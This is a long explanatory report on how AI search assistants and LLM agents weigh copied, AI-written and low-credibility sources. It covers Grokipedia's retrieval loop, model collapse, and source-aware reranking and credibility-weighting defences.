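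Many copies are only partial, as when a newspaper rewrites an agency story but also telephones a witness. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth if each is right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are worth three independent reports. As they share more of their errors, their value falls to 1.7 independent reports, then 1.3, and finally one when they are exact copies. Treating all reports from one source as a single report is therefore correct only when they are exact copies.

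### How people handle shared sources

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people correct for overlapping sources. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. In one round, four equally reliable computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these numbers, which average 7.75. The other group saw the 12 along with 10.5, 11 and 6, which are the averages of 12 and each of the other estimates. Participants who knew how these reports were made could recover the original estimates, since doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9. Those who averaged the four reports got 9.88, because they had counted the 12 several times.

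Enke and Zimmermann explained the arrangement in detail and checked that participants understood it. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 meant a full correction for the overlap and 1 meant none. The published appendix gives a median of 0.68 for people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 for those who saw the original numbers. Tripling the reward made no real difference, but the median fell to 0.00 in a simpler version of the task, so people can evidently make the correction when the problem is easy enough. Participants also differed a good deal, and a statistical model that sorted them into two types put about 17% close to a full correction.

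An earlier version of the study, from 2013, found that the same neglect pushed prices too high or too low when people traded with each other. The neglect also appeared when participants forecast German economic growth from two newspaper articles whose forecasts overlapped.

For *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Some read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and others read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one article on each side. Compared with the third group, confidence in the optimistic view was 15 points higher on a 100-point scale in the group that read four experts, and 13 points higher in the group that read one expert cited four times. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Most participants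 could identify which experts the articles had cited, so they hadn't missed the repetition.

Yousif and colleagues got nearly the same result when they replaced the journalists with students writing essays on a Swedish tax policy. They made this change because an expert chosen by four journalists may be unusually good, which would partly justify the readers' confidence. In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable than a shared one. Compared with seeing one article on each side, their confidence was still 14 points higher with a shared source and 20 points higher with separate sources. The six-point gap wasn't significant, but with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

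People did much better with a story about a bear on a school campus. Several witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while several articles quoting one witness raised it by only 4. Most people understand that repeating a sighting doesn't create another witness. They seem to have more trouble when they can't picture how anyone would check the claim. Many questions people ask an assistant are like this, such as whether a supplement is safe.

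### How language models handle copies

An AI system that searches the news will find many copied articles. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many articles had matches outside the sample. Most of the copies were agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated material.

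The researchers then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, with supporting reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
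| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies greatly increased acceptance by the two small models, and the label made little difference to them. With ten copies, however, acceptance fell back to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report, and the rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

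Schuster and colleagues had left open how far repetition bias extends to reworded copies. In this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. It had no information about whether the reports were independent, so it may have taken the different wording as a sign that they were. When the researchers added a note that the reports were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36% of the claims.

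Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims backed by three labelled copies, compared with 64% of those backed by a single report. If it had correctly counted the copies as one source, it would have accepted about 64% of those claims too. It probably treated the label as a warning.

Some newer models combine evidence very well when they have all the relevant facts. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was and how much reports from the same source shared errors, which nobody tells them on the web. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. Adding an instruction to count each source once made both less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent, but more accurate when the reports were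 exact copies.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than their response to a single message would predict, so not all models simply count each repetition as new evidence. Reworded copies may be the harder problem, since a model can recognise identical text without any information about its origin.

### Cascades among language models

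A cascade also needs each decision to influence later ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and songs with an early lead tended to extend it.

In the new version, 13 language models played many listeners with different backgrounds and tastes. Each listener saw 48 song titles, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one group per model, listeners knew nothing about earlier choices. In eight others, they saw a running count of recommendations, and in another eight, the songs also appeared in order of popularity. All groups started from zero, so any difference between groups of the same kind arose from chance and feedback.

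The counts shifted every model's recommendations away from those of its independent group. The average shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when listeners saw only the counts, and four times as large when the songs were also ordered by popularity. For all 13 models, the first 30 listeners' choices in the ordered lists predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent group did.

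The human groups had also tended to recover. In 15 of the 16 groups that saw download counts, the second half of the choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half. The language models did not consistently improve in this way.

Models with higher scores on a general test of ability herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human result in the ordered lists, while the small Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far as people did. Current models may therefore do better than the averages suggest. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music and the models read lyrics. A song recommendation has no correct answer, so the experiment shows that popularity can reinforce itself among models, but it doesn't show that they would converge on a false statement.

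A position paper on teams of AI agents seems to suggest the opposite, that more capable models are more prone to cascades. *Position* (2026) reports that small models deciding on applications agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. It attributes this to cascades. But copies of one capable model might agree because each would have reached the same decision alone, and agreement rates can't separate the two explanations. Hashemi and colleagues had an independent group for comparison, so their evidence on herding is stronger.

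### What an AI answer changes

A person reading a page of search results may notice that five articles share a headline or credit the same news agency. An AI answer can merge the five into one sentence with several links, which look like separate confirmations. Software that compares text may also miss the shared origin. Metales and colleagues used a detector that linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the rewrites that three language models had produced from the same articles.

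An AI answer can also replace many people's separate evidence with one shared signal. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time on an obscure subject and everyone accepts its answer. They will be wrong together 30% of the time, which is worse than the 25% for cascades in the 1992 model. Assistants do much better than 70% on most ordinary questions, so this matters mainly in data voids. The signal isn't perfectly uniform, since AI Overviews for the same search rarely cite the same pages twice.

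Asking a second assistant may not provide an independent check, because both may have found the same page, as happened with Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* likewise argues that three AI agents that share a model family or a collection of documents may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages suggest.

A popular claim can also look like one that many sources agree on. When many people like to share a claim, it appears on more pages and in more posts, which gives a search system more chances to retrieve it. Grok's news item about Klay Thompson and the bricks is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues showed, using posts they paid for, that this can happen faster than reporters can check a rumour.

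The same features can help stop a cascade. People in the 1992 model see only what others decided, but an AI system can look for evidence, such as a flight record or a fact check. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, one good debunking may be enough to stop it, and an assistant that finds the debunking can pass it on to everyone who asks. Full Fact found far fewer errors in chatbots' answers after it published its articles. That suggests the chatbots often used the new information, though it doesn't show what their users went on to believe.

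No study appears to have followed a false claim from an AI answer to one user and then to a series of other people, so whether real AI products start or speed up cascades among people is still a matter of inference. In the 1992 models, people can see each other's decisions, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is normally private. For a false AI answer to start a cascade, somebody has to act on it or publish it, and others have to give that more weight than their own evidence. Daejon Love's alleged use of an AI Overview screenshot resembles one of these steps. Publishing AI text in bulk, as Elon Musk's xAI does with its online encyclopedia Grokipedia, could supply another.

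A version of Music Lab with human participants and factual questions could test whether AI summaries make cascades worse. Some groups would see an AI summary of earlier participants' answers, others would see the answers themselves, and the rest would see neither. If they do, the groups that read the summaries should settle on an answer sooner, differ more from one another and recover from early mistakes less often.

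## What happens when AI text is published and then retrieved again?

A false AI answer in a private chat misleads one person. Once someone publishes it, other AI systems can pick it up through two feedback loops. In the retrieval loop, a search finds the page and an assistant cites it, sometimes within days. In the training loop, a company includes the page among the billions it uses to train a later model, which takes months or years.

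### How Grokipedia makes its entries

Grokipedia is the best-documented example of the retrieval loop. Elon Musk's xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 entries written by Grok. Musk wanted a rival to Wikipedia, which he considered too liberal, but Grok began by copying from it. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports Musk's statement that programmers had told Grok to work through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

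Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia in its first few days for their paper *What did Elon change?*. About 56% of the entries carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and their text was very close to the original. Some entries without the notice also copied Wikipedia. The one on an Indian power station even kept Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996". Yet only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's references pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites. Anyone who finds the same statement in both encyclopedias could easily mistake the copy for a second source.

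Entries without the notice had weaker sources. Wikipedia's editors blacklist the worst of the sites they have argued about. At least one blacklisted site appeared in 11.7% of these entries, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Across the whole site, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Blacklisted sites made up only about 0.1% of Grokipedia's references, and Wikipedia naturally does well on a blacklist its own editors wrote. But outside credibility ratings also favoured Wikipedia, which took 27.4% of its citations from the better-rated sites, compared with 21.3% for Grokipedia.

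Researchers disagree about whether Grokipedia cites more scholarship than Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most cited, compared with two for Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 200 pairs of articles on core topics and found that in 88% of them, academic sources made up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia's article than in Wikipedia's. The second measure is more useful, because a count of the most cited sites doesn't show what a typical article relies on. But it covers only core topics, where Wikipedia's sourcing is probably at its best.

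Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found two entries about himself. One listed 19 years in minor league baseball and a period managing the Chicago White Sox, because Grok had merged him with a baseball coach of the same name. The other was about the right man but contained 32 errors, even though it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Adair classed only seven of the errors as hallucinations. He also credited Grok with finding useful details in obscure parts of the web that were missing from Wikipedia's article.

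An entry can also repeat a false claim that was already circulating elsewhere. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the original entry about her falsely accused her former research team of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. Grok took the claim from a commentator who had spread it.

Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia entries, which Grok then accepts or rejects. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions and accepting about two-thirds of its own. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting,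 including requests to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Updates resumed only in late September, so for five months an assistant that retrieved an entry got the April version.

### What ChatGPT took from it

In January 2026 the *Guardian* tested GPT-5.2, then the latest model behind ChatGPT. The model cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to "more than a dozen different questions", according to 80.lv's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*. The reporters chose the questions, so the count doesn't show how often the model cites Grokipedia in ordinary use.

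The subjects on which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia are more informative than the number of citations. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell, and the British historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in the libel case that the Holocaust denier David Irving brought and lost. Evans had already complained of several false statements in Grokipedia's entry about him. But Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* reports that the model didn't cite Grokipedia on media bias against Donald Trump, the January 6 riot or HIV. Reporters had covered those subjects at length, and some had criticised Grokipedia's claims about them. This looks like the effect of a data void, as with the Pravda network.

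OpenAI replied that ChatGPT searches a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters against links associated with "high-severity harms". Such filters would let through a wrong date in a historian's biography, which isn't that kind of harm. The company also told The Verge, whose reporting Storyboard18 summarises, that citations let users judge the sources. But few users open them, and those who do will find a long article with dozens of references, which seems like a reasonable place to stop checking.

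Perplexity said it focused on accuracy and the quality of its sources. Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reported that Claude's answers also contained Grokipedia material. Anthropic declined to comment on the record, and xAI did not reply.

### How often assistants cited it

Tracking firms send assistants large numbers of prompts and record the links in their answers. In January, Ahrefs found that about 263,000 of ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts (1.9%) linked to Grokipedia, while about 2.9 million linked to English Wikipedia. Ahrefs also found Grokipedia links in roughly 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Copilot answers, 567 AI Overviews and two Perplexity answers.

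Another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. The gap is partly because Ahrefs counted answers and Profound counted citations. But even if every answer had 20 citations, Ahrefs' figure would be about 0.1% of citations, five to ten times Profound's. The firms must also have used rather different prompts, and neither set is a sample of what people ask.

By March, Grokipedia had 356,200 citations across the AI products that Ahrefs tracks, compared with 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations but an estimated 1,615 times as many visits from search engines, according to *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026). Grokipedia therefore had far more AI citations relative to its search traffic than Wikipedia did.

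However, the site was already falling in Google's results. Peec AI, another tracking firm, found that when Google lowered the site's rankings in late January and early February, AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT also cited it less. Peec AI says this is because ChatGPT relies heavily on Google's search results. GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow* describes a similar case, in which Google removed a site's AI-written local news section from its index and ChatGPT's citations of the site also fell.

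*Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reported further falls in April and August. Ong's (2025) list, *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, which Ahrefs keeps up to date, put Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon, Forbes and *Business Insider* in the top five. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that government health sites, regulators and research sites rose in ChatGPT's US rankings in October. Most answers to logged-out users of ChatGPT's free version involved no search, so the retrieval loop couldn't affect them directly.

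Grokipedia's decline shows that the retrieval loop can be broken, and that one company's ranking decision can largely break it for several products. Google hasn't published its reasons for the demotion, but it may have been responding more to mass-produced pages than to errors. A smaller site with the same errors might not attract the same attention.

### The older loop through Wikipedia

Long before language models, publications copied false claims from Wikipedia and were then cited as evidence for them. In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, someone added a false "Wilhelm" to his many first names on German Wikipedia. *Bild* and *Spiegel Online* were among the outlets that copied it. When Wikipedia editors asked for proof, others cited the *Spiegel Online* article. As a joke, a student wrote on Wikipedia in 2008 that the coati, a relative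 of the raccoon, was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". The claim stayed there for about six years and appeared in British newspapers and an academic book. In 2011 the cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis".

The Wikipedia loop is in one respect worse than Grokipedia's, because a wary reader can at least distrust a link to Grokipedia, while the Wikipedia loop ends with a respected newspaper as the apparent source. A medical journal gave bixonimania the same kind of backing.

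But Wikipedia keeps a dated public record of every edit, so anyone could see that "Wilhelm" appeared there before it appeared in the press. Grokipedia's record is much less dependable. DiResta and Robertson found that after a mass rewrite in March 2026, the site relabelled many accepted edits as rejected. These included nine of ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, although the changes seemed to be in the text. This would make it hard to establish whether an entry or a news story came first. Software can also do the copying at both ends of the AI loop, without a careless journalist.

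### How much AI text do AI answers cite?

Grokipedia is openly AI-written, but most AI-written pages aren't identified as such, so researchers have to use detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a machine wrote a text. In 2025 Originality.ai, which sells such a detector, checked the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited for about 29,000 searches on subjects such as health, money and law. The detector classed 10.4% of the pages as AI-written and couldn't classify roughly another 15%. Google called the study flawed and AI detectors unreliable.

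The marketing firm Graphite reported in the same year that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were mostly AI-written, compared with 14% of those ranking in Google's ordinary search. It also tested the detector it used. The detector flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which people must have written, and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had GPT-4o write. If those rates hold for cited articles, the true share can be worked out from the flagged one:

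true share = (18% − 4.2%) ÷ (99.4% − 4.2%) ≈ 14.5%

The correction is probably incomplete, because Graphite's test used articles straight from the model. AI drafts that a person has edited, or text from a newer model with a different style, may well evade the detector more often. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

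Both studies found that a noticeable minority of the pages cited in AI answers were AI-written, though well under half. Neither study shows how many of those pages are wrong. Even a perfect detector of AI text would pass Thomas Germain's false hot-dog article, which he wrote himself, and flag an accurate leaflet that a hospital drafted with a chatbot.

### Do search systems prefer AI text?

AI text would spread faster if search software ranked it above human text with the same meaning. In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues compared human passages with AI rewrites of similar meaning. They found that neural retrievers, which are search models that match a question to passages by meaning instead of by shared words, tended to rank the rewrites higher. They called this preference source bias.

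*Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposed that retrievers favor AI text because its wording is predictable. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and AI text scores low because a model wrote it by choosing likely words. The researchers had a model rewrite passages at settings that made the wording more or less predictable, and concluded that retrievers overrate predictable text. This could be because retrievers are themselves built on language models.

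Two 2026 papers trace retrievers' preference for AI text to training instead. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* found that the preference changed with the training data. Training on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions and passages, consistently produced a preference for AI text, and training on AI-written collections strengthened it. Training on another collection, NQ320K, shifted retrievers towards human text, while training on a third, SciFact, had no consistent effect. Perplexity didn't explain these differences, even when measured with the retriever itself.

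*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests how training could cause this preference. A retriever learns from examples of passages that do or don't answer a question. If the passages that answer it are also tidier, the retriever can learn to treat tidiness as a sign of relevance, and AI rewrites are usually tidy. Song and colleagues' small models learned to prefer a particular shop in much the same way.

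This helps engineers, who can change the training data but can't make AI text less predictable across the whole web. It also means the original result doesn't apply to every search engine. These experiments used research models, whereas Google adds many other signals and can demote a whole site, as it did with Grokipedia. The preference for AI text may matter more for companies that build a simple search tool from a standard retriever without further checks.

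### Model collapse

A more famous danger of the training loop is that models can deteriorate when trained on earlier models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this decline model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

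When each model is trained on text written by the previous one, rare information disappears first. Suppose one page in 100 mentions a rare plant, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the plant is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn about the plant, and neither can any model after it. Small errors also accumulate, because each model copies the previous one's mistakes and adds some of its own.

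Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original text in each round. In the main version of the experiment, though, each generation's text replaced the last. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, responding in 2024 to an earlier version of the work, objected that data doesn't build up this way, since old web pages mostly stay where they are. They compared replacing the data with adding each new batch to everything before it. For a simple statistical model, they could calculate the error exactly or put a limit on it. If the error from training on the original data is 1:

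error when replacing = n after n rounds

error when accumulating ≤ 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

The terms shrink because each new batch is a smaller share of the data, and its contribution to the squared error scales with the square of that share. The batch added in round three, for example, is a third of the data, so its contribution is scaled by one ninth.

| Rounds | Error when replacing | Limit when accumulating |
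|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

However many rounds follow, the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

### Later results

Research since then has mostly supported both findings. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for data that follows a bell curve when each generation's output completely replaces the real data, and argues that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists accumulating real data as a measure that helps, but warns that a small proportion of AI text can still cause collapse.

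*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that an even smaller share of AI text, as little as 0.1%, can halt progress. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that a model's error stops growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it can stop shrinking as the company adds more data. Both could be true of a model that stays about as good as it is now.

Much of the argument is over what counts as model collapse. *Context Collapse* notes a 2025 complaint that researchers use the term for several different failures. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) defines it as a progressive loss of performance and variety. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) calls a model collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model that improves every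 year can still count as collapsed.

Averages can also hide uneven damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated AI-written data and tested it on school mathematics problems. The training strengthened skills the model already had and weakened the ones it was poor at. If the same happens with knowledge, assistants would stay as accurate on common subjects but get worse on obscure ones, where they already do badly.

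The web is unlikely to reach the extreme case, because human text doesn't vanish when AI text appears, though its share may fall. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates this decline with six stages of training in which the share of real data drops from 100% to about 15%. Companies also choose their training data, and models have kept improving since 2024 while their makers used more AI-written data. Much of that data was produced for training and checked, unlike pages scraped at random.

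### When one false claim survives

Model collapse, often cited as the reason to worry about Grokipedia or AI-written spam, is a loss of variety across everything a model has learned. It wouldn't preserve a false claim about one researcher's team. A model could avoid collapse, score well on every general test and still output the false claim that DiResta's team censored 22 million tweets, because one sentence among billions would hardly affect its average error.

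The two problems can work against each other. Collapse tends to erase whatever is rare, so it would tend to remove a false claim that appears on only one page, along with rare true facts. But if many sites have copied the claim, training on AI text could make it even more common.

The main remedy for model collapse, keeping human text in the training data alongside new AI text, preserves variety but doesn't do much to keep out unreliable claims either. People wrote the glue joke and first spread the story about the tweets. For a single claim, it matters more whether the training data includes a correction and whether the company has removed copies of the claim.

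Nobody seems yet to have traced a false claim from an AI-written page into a later model's memory. Testing this would require a claim that first appeared in AI text and a model trained afterwards, with its search switched off. The false claim that Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, had a baseball career would have been a good candidate, since no human source appears to have made it. But Adair has now written about it, so a future model could learn the story from his article complaining that it was false.

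## What makes AI answers treat weak sources as weak?

Filtering a model's training data takes months to have an effect, and it can't keep out a page published yesterday. Most remedies for weak sources therefore act later, when the system chooses its pages, when the model writes, when the answer reaches the screen, or after someone complains. Better sources won't necessarily make a model report them more accurately, because source quality and reporting accuracy are largely independent.

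### Ranking pages by type of source

A simple retrieval system ranks pages by how closely they match the question, whoever published them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a small change to the ranking:

score = similarity to the question × weight for the type of source

The weights for the source types were chosen by judgement. Peer-reviewed research gets 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, users' posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-written pages 0.30.

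Suppose someone asks whether a herbal tea lowers blood pressure. The system finds a tea seller's blog that matches the question closely and a government page that matches it less well. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government page | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Seller's blog, with the label "blog" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Seller's blog, with the label "established news" | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.675 |

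Ranking by similarity alone would put the seller's blog first, and the weights correctly move it below the government page. But if the seller makes the blog look like a news site and the system labels it as one, the blog returns to the top. The *Kalamazoo Beacon*, the campaign site that posed as a local newspaper, might well get the same undeserved boost.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on ten medical questions and 120 documents. Ten of the documents were false pages they had written to match the questions. They labelled these pages accurately, as users' posts or AI text. The weights raised the share of relevant pages among the top five results from 48% to 72%, but lowered the share of false pages only from 32% to 28%, and for two questions that share rose. False pages with undeservedly good labels were even harder to remove. These figures are rough because there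 were so few questions, but they give little reason to rely on the method against deliberate deception.

The method adds almost no computation, but labelling every site on the web correctly and keeping the labels up to date takes a lot of work. It also doesn't help in a data void where all the pages are of one type. If every page about hot-dog-eating journalists is a blog, multiplying all the scores by 0.50 leaves them in the same order.

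In a separate test by Yao and colleagues, all five models answered more accurately when they chose pages by the perceived authority of their web addresses than when they were given all ten pages. Choosing the pages most relevant to the question made four of the five less accurate than using all ten. Llama 3 8B answered 51% of the yes-or-no questions correctly with all ten pages, about 40% with the most relevant ones and 64% with the most authoritative. The researchers had picked subjects that attract misinformation and deliberately mixed strong and weak sites, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

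### A closed collection or the open web

A stricter approach is to let the model search only pages that somebody has already vetted. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Iceland before the country's August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. It compared two ways for the University of Iceland's public information service on the EU to answer questions with Google's Gemini. One version searched about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. The other searched the web, with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

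The researchers asked both versions 287 questions. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed most of the answers and flagged sources they considered unfit.

| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Answers publishable with minor edits, where the question was answered | 87% | 72% |

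The flags on vetted articles and web pages aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a vetted article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Most of the web flags were for untrustworthiness. Reviewers most often complained that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, or that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available.

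In 87% of its failures, the vetted version replied that the service's articles didn't contain enough information. That reply is far better for a public body than a confident answer from a poor source, but a voter who gets it half of the time will probably go elsewhere. The articles were 13 years old, so a newer collection would have answered more. Keeping a collection current means paying experts to write and revise it for as long as the service runs.

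Telling a model which sites to use is much easier, but it had little effect in a further experiment by Einarsson and colleagues. They ran the web version with and without a list of trusted sites in its instructions, and the list raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. Small technical differences seemed to matter at least as much. The version that the reviewers assessed never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The experimental version used the same model and search tool, yet it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The two versions differed mainly in how they recorded citations, and they ran a few days apart. An audit of one setup may therefore be a poor guide to another that seems nearly identical.

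A service can also combine the two approaches by searching its own articles first and the web only when those aren't enough. Reviewers noticed that several web answers did not use a better article from the service's own archive. The researchers had deliberately left the archive off the list of trusted sites for the test, and they suggest adding it.

AI models can check claims much more accurately when they are given vetted evidence that covers the claim. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna, in which 15 models rated more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to match the ratings of PolitiFact, a fact-checking site with six levels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them on a scale from 0 to 1 that takes all six ratings into account. Without web search or supplied evidence, the models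 scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Longer reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's rarely found relevant pages. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

Much of that rise occurred because models could often find the verdict in the evidence and repeat it. PolitiFact's ratings were the correct answers, and its articles were the evidence. Repeating verdicts is useful to a newsroom when a politician recycles old claims, but it doesn't show that models can judge a claim nobody has checked.

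### Telling the model how far to trust each page

A system can also keep the weak pages and tell the model how credible each one is. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, gave documents a high, medium or low credibility label in this way:

credibility = the lower of (relevance, reduced for age) and (reliability of the source)

Because the lower value counts, a recent page that matches the question perfectly still gets a low label if its source is poor.

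Labels alone had mixed effects. The test paired 480 news questions with articles, half to three-quarters of which were fake. Labels raised the score of one version of Mistral 7B from 0.20 to 0.32 out of 1, but lowered the score of the much larger LLaMA 2 70B from 0.43 to 0.28. Pan and colleagues then trained models on about 15,000 examples whose answers explained how the labels affected them. After this training, a Mistral 7B model scored 0.61.

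Another method changes how the model processes the documents. As a language model writes, numbers called attention weights determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. A model has many sets of these weights, known as attention heads. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, reduced the weights on words from less credible documents. They first converted each document's credibility score to a scale from 0 to 1:

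multiplier = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

If three documents score 10, 8 and 1, the method multiplies their attention weights by 1, 0.78 and 0, then rescales the weights to add up to one. It does this only in the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers, which the researchers identified with 100 practice questions. Changing every head made the models less accurate. The lowest-scoring document always gets a multiplier of zero, so even a page that scores 9 loses all its weight in those heads if the others score 10.

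Llama 3 8B answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with four good documents, and 36.8% after researchers added a false one. CrAM raised accuracy back to 64.4% with perfect credibility scores and to 62.2% with scores from GPT-3.5. Removing the documents that GPT-3.5 scored poorly instead raised it to 57.7%.

A later comparison in *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was less encouraging. It used questions that require combining facts from several documents. Llama 3 8B answered 49.9% of one set correctly without a false document and 19.3% with one.

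| Defence | Right answers with perfect scores | Right answers with a model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| State the scores in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Remove low-scoring documents | Not tested | 38.6% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG | 53.4% | 40.3% |

ReliableRAG, Jiang and colleagues' own method, breaks documents into single facts and scores each one. All three defences tested recovered most or all of the lost accuracy when given perfect credibility scores. When a model produced the scores, every method did much worse, and CrAM did worse than deleting the suspect documents. Engineers already have several workable ways to use credibility scores, but they lack reliable scores.

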